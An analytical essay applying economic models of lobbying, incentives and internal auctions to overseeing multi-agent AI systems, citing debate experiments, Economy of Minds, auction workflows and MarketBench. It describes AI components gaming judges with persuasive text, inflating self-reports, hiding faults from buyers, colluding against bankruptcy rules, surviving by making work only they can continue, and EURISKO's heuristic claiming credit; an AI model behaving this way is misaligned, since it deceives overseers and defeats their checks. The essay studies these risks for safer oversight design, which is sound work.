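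At Sears, executives' bonuses depended on their own unit's results. The clothing unit cut its sales staff, knowing that staff from other departments would have to help its customers. The appliance unit had to pay fees to the unit that managed Kenmore, the company's own appliance brand, so it could make more money from outside brands such as LG and gave them better positions in the shops. Lampert defended the structure, arguing that decentralised organisations produce better information over time.

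These examples are closer to the failure of cooperation in the model of Rajan and colleagues than to lobbying. The units shared shops, customers and brands, and each could raise its own profit at the others' expense. Separate accounts probably made it easier to see which units earned money, but they also rewarded units for passing costs to other units.

It is much harder to say how far the policy contributed to the company's collapse. Revenue fell from about $53 billion in 2006 to about $40 billion in 2012, and Sears filed for bankruptcy in 2018. But sales were already falling before the reorganisation, which coincided with a recession and a housing slump. Sears also faced strong competitors such as Walmart, Home Depot and Amazon, and it spent little on its shops while buying back billions of dollars of its own shares. Some of the former executives may have wanted to blame the structure for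 failures that were partly their own.

### Which of these problems need human motives?

An AI system is unlikely to reproduce the whole of Scharfstein and Stein's model. A manager's threat to leave works because other employers exist, but AI components can't resign, so the retention constraint has no direct counterpart. Neither does the bargain in which a chief executive offers a manager capital to save cash. Friendship and worry about layoffs are also specific to humans.

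A router trained to maximise a judge's approval is loosely comparable to a company's chief executive. Nobody has bargained with the router, but its reward differs from what the overseer wants, much as the chief executive's interests differ from the investors'.

Influence activity requires only that a component's reward depend on a decision that something other than good work can sway. In the early runs of Kenton and colleagues, the critic's long reports won, so training made long reports more common. This didn't require the critic to want anything from its judge. If the critic has a word limit, the equation *e* + *r* = *h* also applies, because the words it uses to impress the judge can't be used to describe real faults.

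The argument that weak divisions lobby more may also apply to AI components. A component that can't solve a problem has little to lose by trying to persuade the judge that it has, while one that can solve it can earn its reward that way. If this conjecture is right, gaming would be most common on the hardest problems, where the judge is also likely to need the most help.

Scorched-earth behaviour can arise only if a component gains from staying in use. A component trained on separate tasks and rewarded for each answer has nothing to gain this way. An agent might in a system like *Economy of Minds*, which removes agents when their money runs out. If an agent left its work in a form only it could continue, it might keep winning the right to take the next step, and so survive longer than a more useful agent. Selection could favour this habit even if no agent planned it.

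How hard it is to ignore lobbying depends on how the overseer uses what the components say. A program could follow a fixed rule to disregard every argument, where an executive would be tempted to reconsider. But an overseer who sets up a debate wants good arguments to persuade the judge, and this gives the debaters a reason to look for bad arguments that also persuade it.

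## How do firms limit lobbying, and do the same limits suit AI systems?

Milgrom and Roberts (1988), in *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations*, describe three ways an organisation can discourage excessive lobbying. It can limit who has access to decision-makers and who takes part in decisions. It can change its criteria so that decisions favour people who do their productive work well. It can also pay people to spend their time as the organisation wishes. They conclude that an efficient organisation changes access and criteria first, and uses financial incentives only as a last resort.

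### How the remedies work in firms

*An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries* (Powell, 2013) explains when it makes sense to limit access. In its model, two managers must work together but disagree about what to do. One makes the decisions, and the other can spend time slanting the evidence, for example by rewording the questions in a consumer focus group. The second manager does more of this when the disagreement is larger, when the decision matters more to him, and when the evidence carries more weight.

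Under a closed-door policy, the decision-maker never sees the evidence, so nobody has a reason to slant it. But she has to decide using only what she already knows. Powell finds that the policy is worthwhile if the decision-maker already knows a lot and if the evidence would be so informative that people would slant it heavily.

This may explain why some apparently bad management practices persist. Surveys of manufacturers have found that firms with such practices perform worse. Powell points out that internal disagreement could cause both the practices and the poor performance, because it hurts performance and makes a closed-door policy more attractive. If so, forcing these firms to adopt an open-door policy would make them perform even worse. The argument assumes that firms choose their practices well, and Powell accepts that some may be making mistakes.

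Rules about who gets what can also discourage lobbying. Promotion by seniority sometimes puts the wrong person in a job, but it leaves employees little reason to flatter the boss. Milgrom and Roberts observed in 1990 that Japanese firms promoted largely by seniority and paid people of the same age similar wages, which let them consult employees widely without encouraging much lobbying. Some universities require each school to cover its costs from its own revenue, so a department gains less by complaining that another is better funded. But money then can't easily move to where it would do the most good.

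A fixed rule does the least harm when a decision matters a lot to the people affected but little to the organisation. If two teams want the same office, the firm will produce about as much whichever team gets it, so drawing lots loses almost nothing and saves both teams the trouble of making a case. But drawing lots to choose between two proposed factories could cost the firm far more than the lobbying would.

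Direct incentives, such as a bonus for output, discourage lobbying because a manager who lobbies gives up a bonus they could have earned by working. These incentives depend on a good measure of output, and Gibbons (2009), in *Inside Organizations*, shows how a poor measure limits them. Suppose a programmer can put effort into real fixes, *a*₁, or into tricks that only make the program pass its tests, *a*₂. Each kind of effort costs the programmer half its square. The tests measure *a*₁ + *a*₂, but only *a*₁ is worth anything to the firm. A bonus of 1 per unit would produce as much trickery as real work. The best bonus is 0.5 per unit, which gives the firm and programmer a combined gain of 0.25. They could gain 0.5 if the firm could measure real fixes alone.

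### How much weight should a report carry?

There are many choices between ignoring a report and taking it at full value. The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate how to compare them.

A component's merit, θ, is the amount of compute it should get above or below the average. Merit has a mean of 0 and a variance of σ². The component inflates its report by *b*, so it reports θ + *b*, and the inflation takes *cb*²/2 in effort. The overseer subtracts the inflation she expects and multiplies the result by *s*, her sensitivity to the report, which is 0 if she ignores it and 1 if she acts on it fully.

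If the component values each unit of compute at *v*, one more unit of inflation brings it *sv* and costs it *cb*. It therefore inflates until

*b* = *sv*/*c*.

The overseer can work this out too, so she subtracts the right amount and the component receives *s*θ. Her loss has two parts. The first is the average squared gap between what the component gets and what it should get, and the second is the wasted effort:

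total loss = (1 − *s*)²σ² + *s*²*v*²/(2*c*).

The loss is lowest when

*s* = σ²/(σ² + *v*²/(2*c*)).

With σ² = 4, *v* = 2 and *c* = 1, the best sensitivity is 2/3.

| Sensitivity | Inflation | Loss from misallocation | Wasted effort | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 1.78 | 0.22 | 2.00 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

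In the last row, the component inflates its report by 2, the overseer subtracts 2, and the allocation is exactly right, so the component's effort is wasted. Reporting honestly would still have been worse for the component, because the overseer would have subtracted 2 anyway. It would have saved effort worth 2 but lost two units of compute worth 4. If the overseer trusted the component and subtracted nothing, the component would have just as much to gain by inflating. Gibbons makes the same argument about lobbying in firms, where the amount can't be zero because a boss who expected none would be easy to influence.

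Lowering the sensitivity from 1 to 0.9 adds only 0.04 to the loss from misallocation but saves 0.38 in effort. The small loss from this first change may partly explain why Milgrom and Roberts recommend changing the criteria before resorting to pay.

The best sensitivity is lower when the prize is larger or the report is easier to inflate. If *c* were 0.1 instead of 1, the best sensitivity would fall to about 0.17 and the loss would rise to 3.33, not much less than the loss from ignoring the report. This is a concern for AI systems because a language model can produce persuasive text with very little compute.

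The illustration also assumes that the overseer knows exactly how much to subtract. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study cases where some people are better at gaming than others, so a high score could reflect merit or skill at gaming. They count only errors in the allocation, not wasted effort. In their numerical example, merit and gaming ability vary equally and independently. Even with a correction for average gaming, their formula gives a loss of 1 at full sensitivity to scores, which is no better than ignoring them. The best sensitivity is about 0.59, with a loss of 0.29.

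In a contest between AI components, the bigger problem is probably that a judge may have no way of knowing how much of a component's success comes from persuasion. Wasted words matter less, because generating a few thousand of them takes little compute.

### Should components share a reward?

Relative pay, which rewards managers for doing better than their colleagues, encourages them to gather information but can discourage them from sharing it. *The Design of Information Acquisition and Sharing* (Migrow and Squintani, 2023) models two division managers who can each research their own market, at a cost, and tell the other what they find. The two markets may be identical or unrelated, and headquarters can link each manager's pay to either division's results.

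If the markets are likely enough to be identical and research is cheap enough, headquarters should link each manager's pay to the *other* division's results. Suppose the markets are identical, and one manager skips the research and sends a made-up report. He still receives his colleague's real findings, so his division does fairly well. The colleague combines real findings with invented ones and does worse. Most of the damage appears in the colleague's results, so linking the first manager's pay to those results is the most effective way to punish the made-up report.

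Paying managers for their own results is better when the markets are less alike, because the made-up report then does less damage to the colleague. It is also better if a manager who skipped the research would admit it, because the colleague could then ignore him.

BP split its exploration business into almost 50 units in the early 1990s, according to Migrow and Squintani. The heads of these units concentrated on their own results until BP began to reward and promote them for helping other units as well. Migrow and Squintani also cite a survey of 500 American companies, in which productivity rose by about 4.5 to 5.5 per cent at those that adopted profit-sharing. These companies may have made other changes at the same time, so the survey doesn't show how much of the gain came from profit-sharing.

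In a constant-sum debate, one debater's gain is the other's loss, as in an extreme form of relative pay. This gives both debaters a reason to look for useful facts, but also to hide those that favour the opponent. If they instead shared a reward for winning the judge's approval, a critic could earn it by keeping quiet about a broken program. Rewarding both for a correct verdict would avoid this, but the overseer would need to know the right answer during training.

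*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examines teams of language models in which agents failed to share information even though they lost nothing by sharing it. The researchers added a bonus for sharing, which helped distinguish models that were unwilling to cooperate from those that were unable to. Some models then sent information that nobody had requested, because the bonus covered every truthful delivery. The system cancelled duplicate transfers, so agents couldn't collect the bonus twice for the same information.

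The experimenters also hid information about other agents to make the task feel less like a competition. This can help models that cooperate unreliably but also remove signals that more sophisticated agents use to coordinate.

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes a training method that rewards agents for giving or requesting information that helps teammates find the correct answer. The value of a message depends on what its recipients already know. A program calculates the reward from records of who had which information, so agents have no learned judge to persuade. After training, agents shared more of their private information. This is evidence that a well-designed reward can reduce withholding, but both experiments involved teammates, so they don't show that it would do so between rivals in a debate.

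### Which remedies suit AI systems?

The closest AI equivalent of limited access is a limit on how much a component may write. The overlong reports in Kenton and colleagues' early runs are some evidence for such a limit. But like limited access in a firm, a short limit can keep out useful information, because a critic that needs 300 words to explain a subtle fault can't explain it in 100.

A router could also follow a fixed rule, such as dividing compute equally or by results on hidden tests. The idea that this would limit lobbying seems to rest only on an analogy with firms so far. A fixed rule should work best for choices that hardly affect the output, such as which of two similar components handles a routine task.

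The analogy with smaller prizes also seems to lack a direct test. In the illustration, halving *v* would cut the lowest possible loss from 1.33 to 0.44. But some common training methods rescale rewards automatically, so halving all the rewards in a debate might have no effect. A designer would probably have to make the judge's verdict a smaller part of the total reward and base the rest on something harder to influence.

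The remaining option is to tie rewards to outcomes, such as whether a program passes hidden tests or, in some auctions, whether a component completes the task it won. The two team experiments show that rewards based on records can change what agents share. Milgrom and Roberts treat direct incentives as a last resort for firms, but the order could be different for AI systems. Components earn no wages, so the main difficulty with outcome-based rewards is measuring the outcome. Where a reliable test exists, it makes sense to use it first, but overseers most need debate for tasks that have no such test.

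### Can an overseer keep to her own rule?

The best sensitivity in the illustration works only if the component expects the overseer to keep to it. Suppose she announces a sensitivity of 2/3, and the component believes her and inflates its report by 1.33. Once she has the report, she can subtract 1.33 and learn the component's merit exactly. The component has already spent its effort, so acting fully on the corrected report would reduce her loss from 1.33 to 0.89. But a component that foresees this will inflate by 2, and her loss will be 2. A promise to ignore lobbying has the same weakness, and Milgrom and Roberts say that such policies are not "dynamically consistent".

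Frankel and Kartik find the same temptation in their example. The designer chooses a sensitivity of 0.59 but would prefer 0.74 once she sees the data. If she keeps adjusting the rule to fit the latest data, she ends up at 0.68, and the loss is about 0.32 instead of 0.29. The difference is small here, but it can be very large when those with the least merit are the best at gaming. In the most extreme version, a designer who can commit to a rule gets almost every allocation right, while one who can't does little better than if she had ignored the data.

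Managers can limit their own ability to respond to lobbying. Powell's examples include filling their schedules, working far from the people who want their attention, and deciding before all the information arrives. They can also leave the decision to someone who always follows the rules.

An overseer of an AI system can write the rule into a program, but usually she can also rewrite the program. Whether this matters depends on how the components learn. A component that learns only from past rewards can't respond to a change that hasn't happened yet. The overseer could train it with a sensitivity of 2/3, stop the training, and then act fully on its reports. In the illustration, she would get the loss of 0.89 without causing more inflation. This follows from the model and isn't an experimental result. The method would fail if the component kept learning, or if it could work out how the overseer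 would use its report and inflate it to match.

Many overseers will want to update the judge whenever a component finds a new way to exploit it. Frankel and Kartik describe a similar process of repeated adjustment. Each update may be the best response to the latest behaviour, but the process can settle on a rule that encourages too much gaming. Their result suggests giving the judge's verdict somewhat less weight than the latest data would justify.

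Commitment is also less useful to an overseer who buys components from an outside supplier. Frankel and Kartik give the example of banks that use credit scores. A single bank that gives the scores less weight has little effect on how borrowers behave, but it makes worse lending decisions than its competitors. Similarly, if a supplier trains one model for thousands of customers, a single customer who gives the model's claims less weight will probably not make it more honest. A company that trains its own components has more to gain from keeping to a rule.

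## How can an auction decide which AI component acts?

An overseer who can't trust a component's assessment of its own merits can charge it for the right to act. A component that overrates itself then loses money, and one that keeps losing money drops out. This is winner-picking, as in a firm's headquarters, except that the overseer relies partly on prices to judge the components.

The main difficulty is that most tasks take several steps and give a reward only at the end. If a program works, the component that acted last shouldn't get the whole reward, because other components planned and wrote the code. The auction needs a way to pass some of the reward back to them.

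### The bucket brigade

In the 1980s, the computer scientist John Holland proposed an auction for his classifier systems, which consisted of many simple rules, each with a condition and an action. Rules whose conditions were met could bid to post a message on a shared board, where it might trigger other rules. Under a scheme Holland called the bucket brigade, each rule that acts passes its bid to the rule that acted before it.

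Suppose that components A, B and C work on a task in turn and bid 3, 5 and 8. Nobody acted before A, so A pays its bid to the system. C finishes the task and earns a reward of 10.

| Component | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 10 | 2 |

Only C receives the reward, but A and B also profit because each left the task in a state that the next component would pay more for. If B does better work and the task earns 12, C can afford to bid 10, and B's profit rises from 3 to 5. B can then pay more for A's work. Over many repetitions, changes in the final reward come to affect what even the first component earns.

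The payments also limit which sets of rules can survive. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, point out that rules go broke unless the rules that act after them bid more on average. A human programmer would naturally give the most urgent rules the highest bids, but if those rules act early, the payments could bankrupt them.

### Taking credit for others' work

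Classifier systems never learned to link rules into chains that solved interesting problems. Baum and Durdanovic blame this partly on free-riding. Several rules could be active at once, and those active when a reward arrived usually shared it. A rule could therefore be rewarded for being active at the right moment, even if its action did harm.

For example, suppose two useful rules each bid 4 and share a reward of 10, making a profit of 1 each. If a third rule that does nothing useful bids 1 and is active at the same time, each rule receives 3.33. The useless rule gains 2.33, while the useful ones each lose 0.67 every time and eventually go broke.

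Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a similar problem in a program without an auction. The program invented heuristics, or rules of thumb for making discoveries, and rated how much each was worth. One of the first, H59, soon had a rating close to the maximum of 999. Lenat found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This was hard to prevent because the heuristics could change any of the program's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the program couldn't modify it.

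H59 took credit without paying for it. In a bucket brigade where only one component can act at a time, it would have to buy its turn. Suppose a useless component, D, tries to act between B and C in the first example. It has to outbid C, so it pays B 8.10. It then does nothing, C buys the unchanged task for 8, and D loses 0.10. D can profit only if its work raises the next bid by more than the 0.10 it overpaid.

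### Property rights and the Hayek machine

The computer scientist Eric Baum built this protection into a system he called the Hayek machine, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had argued that prices let people coordinate by using knowledge that no central authority possesses. In the design Baum describes in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), prices come to estimate the future reward from using each agent. The machine uses these prices to select the agent with the highest estimate and to admit new agents only if they are likely to do better than their direct competitors.

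The design relies on property rights and conservation of money. Each auction gives the whole task to one agent, which alone can act on it, sell it or collect a reward from it. The owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. When agents trade, the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, so trading can't create money. In the first example, the three profits add up to 7, which is the reward of 10 minus the 3 that A paid to the system. If all the other agents make only profitable trades, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing what the outside world pays.

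In the version Baum and Durdanovic tested, the agents were short programs that began as random code. Each agent simulated its own action, estimated the value of the result, and bid that amount or all its money, whichever was less. An agent with more than ten times the standard start-up capital paid for a mutated copy of itself and usually took a tenth of the copy's profits. All agents paid a small tax on computation, and the system removed any agent whose money fell below its start-up capital.

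In the main test, Blocks World, the system had to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time, and it received a reward only for a finished copy. The economy solved almost all random problems with stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods of the time solved stacks of at most eight. It also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube.

The experiments that broke the economy's rules are more relevant to safety. In one, a lottery chose the winner, with each agent's chance proportional to its bid. A bid of 2 against 8 would win one time in five, so an owner could no longer be sure of keeping the task. These runs never solved problems with more than six blocks and made no progress on the Rubik's cube. When Baum and Durdanovic allowed money to appear from nowhere, the system learned to exploit the source instead of solving hard problems. When the tax drained money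 too quickly, the economy collapsed into essentially random agents. These agents were too simple to intend to cheat, so the payment rules alone were enough to produce gaming.

### What if components choose their own bids?

When winners pay their own bids, a component has an incentive to bid less than its turn is worth. If C's expected earnings are 10, a bid of 10 leaves it no profit, but a lower bid pays B less than its work was worth.

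In 2020, Michael Chang and colleagues studied components that learn to bid in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a turn is worth 10 to a component and its rival bids 7. If the component bids 10, it wins, pays 7 and gains 3. Bidding 8 would bring the same gain, and bidding 6 would lose the auction. If the rival bid 11, the component could win only by paying 11, for a loss of 1. Bidding the true value is therefore never worse than any other bid. As *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* summarises the result, the best way to do the whole task is then an equilibrium, provided each component considers only its current transaction.

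The remaining problem is that the winner pays the previous component only 7 for work worth 10. Either the previous component goes without the other 3, or the system has to supply it. Chang and colleagues solved this by assuming that every component has an exact copy. The two highest bids are then both 10, so the previous component receives the full value, but the winner makes no profit.

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* objects that nobody would enter a market to earn no profit, or copy their own agent to compete with themselves. This is a serious problem for a market open to outside suppliers. It matters less to an overseer who owns all the components, because the components can't refuse to take part. But if the system removes bankrupt components, even one that breaks even on average will eventually go bankrupt through a run of bad luck and be removed.

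### Economy of Minds

*Economy of Minds*, published in June 2026, applies Baum's approach to language models. Each agent has two prompts. The first asks whether the agent should act on the task in its current state, and agents that answer yes enter the auction. The second tells the agent what to do if it wins.

When a new agent first qualifies for an auction, the system sets its bid slightly above the highest competing bid and never changes it. The newcomer wins at least once, and its balance then shows whether its work was worth the price. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the model choose bids, giving all agents the same bid, and making bids proportional to wealth, as Holland had. The fixed rule worked best. They connect this result to Baum's finding that adjustable bids can create speculative bubbles.

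Agents also pay a periodic rent, so even one that never acts eventually runs out of money. The system can fill vacancies with variations on the richest agent's prompts, which Qi and colleagues call exploitation. It can also revise the prompts of a failed agent, which they call exploration.

#### Why good agents should survive

Suppose an agent wins an auction in a recurring situation. Its expected profit is *V* − *b*, where *V* is its expected income from the reward and the next agent's payment, and *b* is its bid. If *b* is greater than *V*, the agent loses money on average and eventually goes bankrupt. If *b* is well below *V*, the agent makes a profit, but a good newcomer can outbid it and still profit.

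Qi and colleagues prove that in the long run the highest surviving bid, β, satisfies

*V*\* − ε ≤ β ≤ *V*\*,

where *V*\* is the expected income of the best possible agent and ε is the largest amount by which a newcomer can outbid existing agents. If *V*\* is 10 and ε is 0.5, the highest surviving bid is between 9.5 and 10. No agent can survive indefinitely by bidding more than its own expected income, so this agent's income must be at least 9.5. The auction therefore selects an agent that is almost as good as the best.

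The proof assumes that the situation recurs forever and that payoffs are bounded and don't change systematically over time. It also assumes that whenever bids are too low, the system has some chance of creating a nearly ideal agent. Stable payoffs are doubtful in an evolving economy, because each agent's income depends on the next agent's bid, which changes as agents come and go. The mathematics agents also trained on only 100 problems, far fewer than the endless repetition the proof assumes.

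For safety, the bigger limitation is that *V*\* measures income. If the reward came from a judge whom false proofs could fool, an agent that wrote convincing false proofs might have the highest expected income, and the theorem would then predict that such agents survive.

#### The experiments

In mathematics, the economy's best run rose from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent. That beat a single agent's 51.9 per cent, but the economy's average run did not. Its planners, executors and verifiers could each write only 64 to 256 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time, while the single agent used the same model without that limit. Qi and colleagues also tested the system on chip design, where the score is energy use multiplied by delay, so lower is better. The system scored 39.3 and a single agent scored 43.1.

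They then removed parts of the system in a test on financial research:

| Version | Mean accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Full economy | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No exploitation | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No exploration | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auction reduced the mean by 4.5 points, less than one question on a 20-question test. Removing exploitation or exploration reduced it much more. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from replacing agents rather than from choosing which one acts. But the two effects are hard to separate, because the system uses the balances from the auctions to decide which agents to replace.

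The mathematics results depended less on the amounts of money. Raising the rent tenfold, cutting rewards to a fifth or quadrupling them lowered the mean from 43.9 per cent to between 39.0 and 41.8 per cent.

To test whether one powerful agent would take over, the researchers also added an agent with all four tools to the financial test, where each ordinary agent had only one. It briefly multiplied but soon shrank back to a single copy, while some kinds of single-tool agent grew to between five and eight copies. This is some evidence against monopoly, though only from a small population.

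*Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports that the researchers still plan to compare these economies with single models that have the same computing budget. Some of their advantage over a single agent may therefore come from using more computation.

### Auctions with learned bids

In October 2026, *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* tested language-model agents that set their own prices. Each agent has a small neural network that estimates what the next agent will pay, subtracts the cost of the agent's own computation, and bids a fraction of the result. In the most successful of the four bidding methods, the network lowers this fraction after the agent wins an auction and raises it after the agent loses one.

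A simulated translation task shows why such a market needs competition. Agents specialise in pairs of languages, and translating from French to English through Spanish costs much less than translating directly. If only one agent can take the next step, it has no reason to bid more than the minimum. The previous agent then can't cover its costs and goes bankrupt, which removes a bidder from an earlier auction, so the failure spreads back along the chain.

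Two of the four bidding methods kept the market working with two agents per language pair, and all four did with four agents per pair. An overseer who relies on this kind of auction therefore needs several components for each kind of step, including checking steps.

The market did well on Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level mathematics problems. Some agents wrote solutions, others checked them, and others refined them. Another agent could submit the current answer by outbidding the rest, so work continued only when one of the others bid more. The alternatives included a prompted router, a language model instructed to decide whether each solution needed refining.

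| Method | Accuracy | Refinements per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 69.17% | 0 |
| Always refine twice | 71.80% | 2 |
| Prompted router | 72.59% | 0.24 |
| Auction | 74.83% | 0.28 |

The auction outperformed the router by 2.24 points, a statistically significant difference, but required about one extra refinement for every 25 problems.

The results elsewhere depended heavily on how the agents learned to bid. In a test that required finding and combining information from four collections of documents, the market solved 73.4 per cent of tasks with the best learning method and only 40.0 per cent with another. A single agent using the same model solved 48.4 per cent. A single agent using a stronger model solved 78.8 per cent, but cost about ten times as much as the market.

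On HotpotQA, where questions require evidence from more than one document, the market scored 85.0 per cent and a single agent using the same model scored 84.8. The market cost about eight times as much as the single agent, mostly because of a separate model called the assessor.

The assessor rates how useful each agent would be at the next step, and the agents base their bids on its ratings. In the document-collection test, the assessor's instructions were to rate the agent that writes the final answer 0 or 1 out of 10 until the other agents had found the necessary facts. The assessor and the people who wrote its instructions therefore did some of the planning, so the market is less decentralised than it first appears and the results aren't due to the auction alone.

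*Agora*, from July 2026, is even closer to a central router. A planner divides a question into at most four steps, and the system gives each step to the model with the highest value of

*p*^γ − β*C*,

where *p* is the model's corrected confidence that it will succeed and *C* combines its price and speed. The overseer chooses β, the weight on cost, and γ, which controls how much differences in confidence matter. The agents don't pay each other, so no reward passes back from later steps to earlier ones.

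Agora scored 93.3 per cent on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, against 89.5 per cent for its stronger model working alone. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference is about one correct answer. On the much larger MMLU-Pro test, planning raised accuracy from 68.1 to 70.0 per cent and the auction raised it to 71.9. But 1.2 points of the auction's gain depended on telling the system which earlier answers were correct. Without any correction for overstated confidence, the auction did worse than a single model on four of the five main tests.

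Agora's formula makes the overseer's priorities explicit. On a test of visual mathematics, raising β from 0.001 to 0.5 increased the cheaper model's share of the work from 21.5 to 78.5 per cent, while accuracy fell from 55.3 to 51.1 per cent.

### What could an overseer learn from the payments?

An auction with payments leaves a record that might help an overseer, though none of these experiments tests oversight. The record shows who acted, as an ordinary log does, and also how much the next component valued the result. In the first example, it would show that B bought the task for 5 and sold it for 8. If the task later failed, an investigator could begin with the steps where the price rose most.

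A payment record could also expose a component that earns money without improving results. The overseer should check where money enters the system as well, since the agents in the Hayek machine exploited any source of money that didn't depend on solving problems. In *Economy of Minds*, for example, new agents start with some money they haven't earned.

But the price of a component's work is only what the next component will pay, which may differ from what the work is worth. Suppose B discovers a serious fault in the task after paying 5 for it. If B reveals the fault, the next bid might fall from 8 to 1, and B would lose 4. If B hides the fault, C pays 8 and bears the loss when the task earns nothing. C might eventually learn to pay less for B's work, or go bankrupt, but until then B profits from hiding faults.

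This possibility follows from the payment rule, not from the experiments' findings. Baum's property rights don't prevent it, because C buys the task voluntarily and money is conserved. It's particularly worrying for a component that checks others' work, since it has to buy the work before inspecting it and may lose money by reporting what it finds.

The payment record may also be unavailable when the overseer needs it. *Economy of Minds* uses payments only during training. Afterwards, the fixed bids still determine which agent acts, but there are no new payments to help an overseer investigate a failure. Agora has no payments at any stage.

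Qi and colleagues prove that malicious agents eventually go bankrupt, but they define a malicious agent as one that bids more than it can expect to earn in every recurring situation. The proof doesn't cover a harmful agent that makes a profit. Bankruptcy also may not stop agents that collude, because payments within a group cancel out. The group can survive if it receives at least as much from outsiders as it pays them, and Qi and colleagues accept that it might become a monopoly. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* leaves malicious bidding and collusion to future work.

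A more direct safety test would add a harmful but profitable agent to one of these economies. Researchers could then test whether investigators find it faster with the payment record than with an ordinary log. They could also train the economy on a weak judge's verdicts and check its answers against the truth, to see whether the richest agents were the most accurate or only the most persuasive.

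## Do AI components report their abilities truthfully?

An overseer often has to choose a component before seeing its work. The simplest method is to ask each component for its chance of success and pick the one that reports the highest, but this favours components that overstate their chances. If one component has a 60 per cent chance and reports it accurately, another with a 50 per cent chance can still get the task by reporting 70.

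The second component may be wrong about its own ability. This is a problem of calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rate. Or it may estimate its chance of success at 50 per cent but report 70 to get chosen, which is strategic inflation. Better information about its own record might correct an honest mistake, but the component has an incentive to keep inflating as long as that helps it get chosen.

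### Paying for results

The overseer usually needs to know both a component's cost and its chance of success. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (2014) gives the example of a company hiring contractors. A company that compares only costs may hire a cheap contractor that usually fails, but only the contractors know how likely they are to succeed.

Suppose an overseer gives a task to the component that states the highest probability of success, and pays it a fixed sum if it succeeds. If the work costs the components nothing, every component will claim to be certain of success, as Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2013) show in *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*. Their solution makes the payment depend on the result and charges the winner for the opportunity.

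Suppose a task is worth 10 to the overseer. Component A succeeds with probability 0.6 at a cost of 1, so its surplus (expected value minus cost) is 5. Component B succeeds with probability 0.7 at a cost of 3, so its surplus is 4. The component that declares the higher surplus wins the task. It receives 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and either way it pays the surplus the loser declared. If both tell the truth, A wins and expects to earn 6 − 1 − 4 = 1.

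If B reports a probability of 0.9, its declared surplus rises to 6 and it wins. But its real chance is 0.7, so its expected payoff is 7 − 3 − 5 = −1. As in a second-price auction, a component's report affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so overstating or understating its surplus can't raise its expected payoff.

When A wins, it pays the overseer 4 whether or not it succeeds. The overseer pays A 10 for a success, which is what the work is worth, and nothing for a failure, which produces nothing of value. The overseer therefore ends up with 4 either way, while A bears all the risk, gaining 5 if it succeeds and losing 5 if it fails.

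The method works only if the overseer can check whether the task succeeded and the components respond to the payoff, including possible losses. When B overclaims, it gains 2 if it succeeds and loses 8 if it fails. Suppose B has only 3 units of money and the system removes bankrupt agents, as *Economy of Minds* does. B can then lose at most 3, so if it cares only about its balance, it expects to gain 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 by overclaiming.

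The components also must not collude. If B agreed to declare a surplus of 0, A would pay nothing and expect to gain 5 instead of 1, at the overseer's expense.

Porter and colleagues find that the rule still works when a component might skip the work to save effort, because the component would then lose the payment. They leave open whether it works when a component fails maliciously, even when it loses by doing so. They also prove that when one task depends on another, no rule can have all three of these properties: it always chooses the best components, it makes truthful reporting the best policy whatever the other components do, and it protects both the components and the overseer from expected losses. A modified rule makes truthful reporting the best policy only if the other components are truthful too. These limits matter for the multi-step tasks that the bucket brigade was designed for.

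### Do models know what they can do?

Rewarding components for results removes a reason to lie, but it doesn't ensure that they estimate their chances accurately. If B sincerely but wrongly believed that its chance of success was 0.9, it would still win the task and lose 1 on average.

*MarketBench*, published in April 2026, tested whether six language models could predict their own performance on 93 software-repair tasks. Before each task, a model read the problem and estimated its chance of solving it in one attempt and the number of tokens it would use. The request did not reward high estimates, so the models' errors were probably honest mistakes.

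| Model | Stated chance | Actual success | Estimated tokens | Actual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

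Gemini and GPT-5.2 solved the same share of tasks, but their average confidence differed by almost 30 points. Only the two Claude models predicted their own results better than a forecaster who always gave the average success rate. Newer models have since replaced all six and may predict their own results better.

The researchers then turned each forecast into a bid, the lowest price at which the model would expect to break even. With a stated chance of *p* and a penalty of $2 for failure, this was

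bid = (token cost + 2(1 − *p*)) ÷ *p*.

A model won the auction if its bid was below a limit drawn at random between $0 and $1. A model that gave itself less than a two-thirds chance of solving a task would need to bid more than $1, so it could never win. GPT-5.2 won only 5.4 per cent of its auctions and earned $0.006 per task. It would have earned $0.385 if it had known exactly which tasks it could solve. Gemini won 84.6 per cent and earned $0.303 out of a possible $0.391. In this auction, underconfidence reduced a model's earnings more than overconfidence did.

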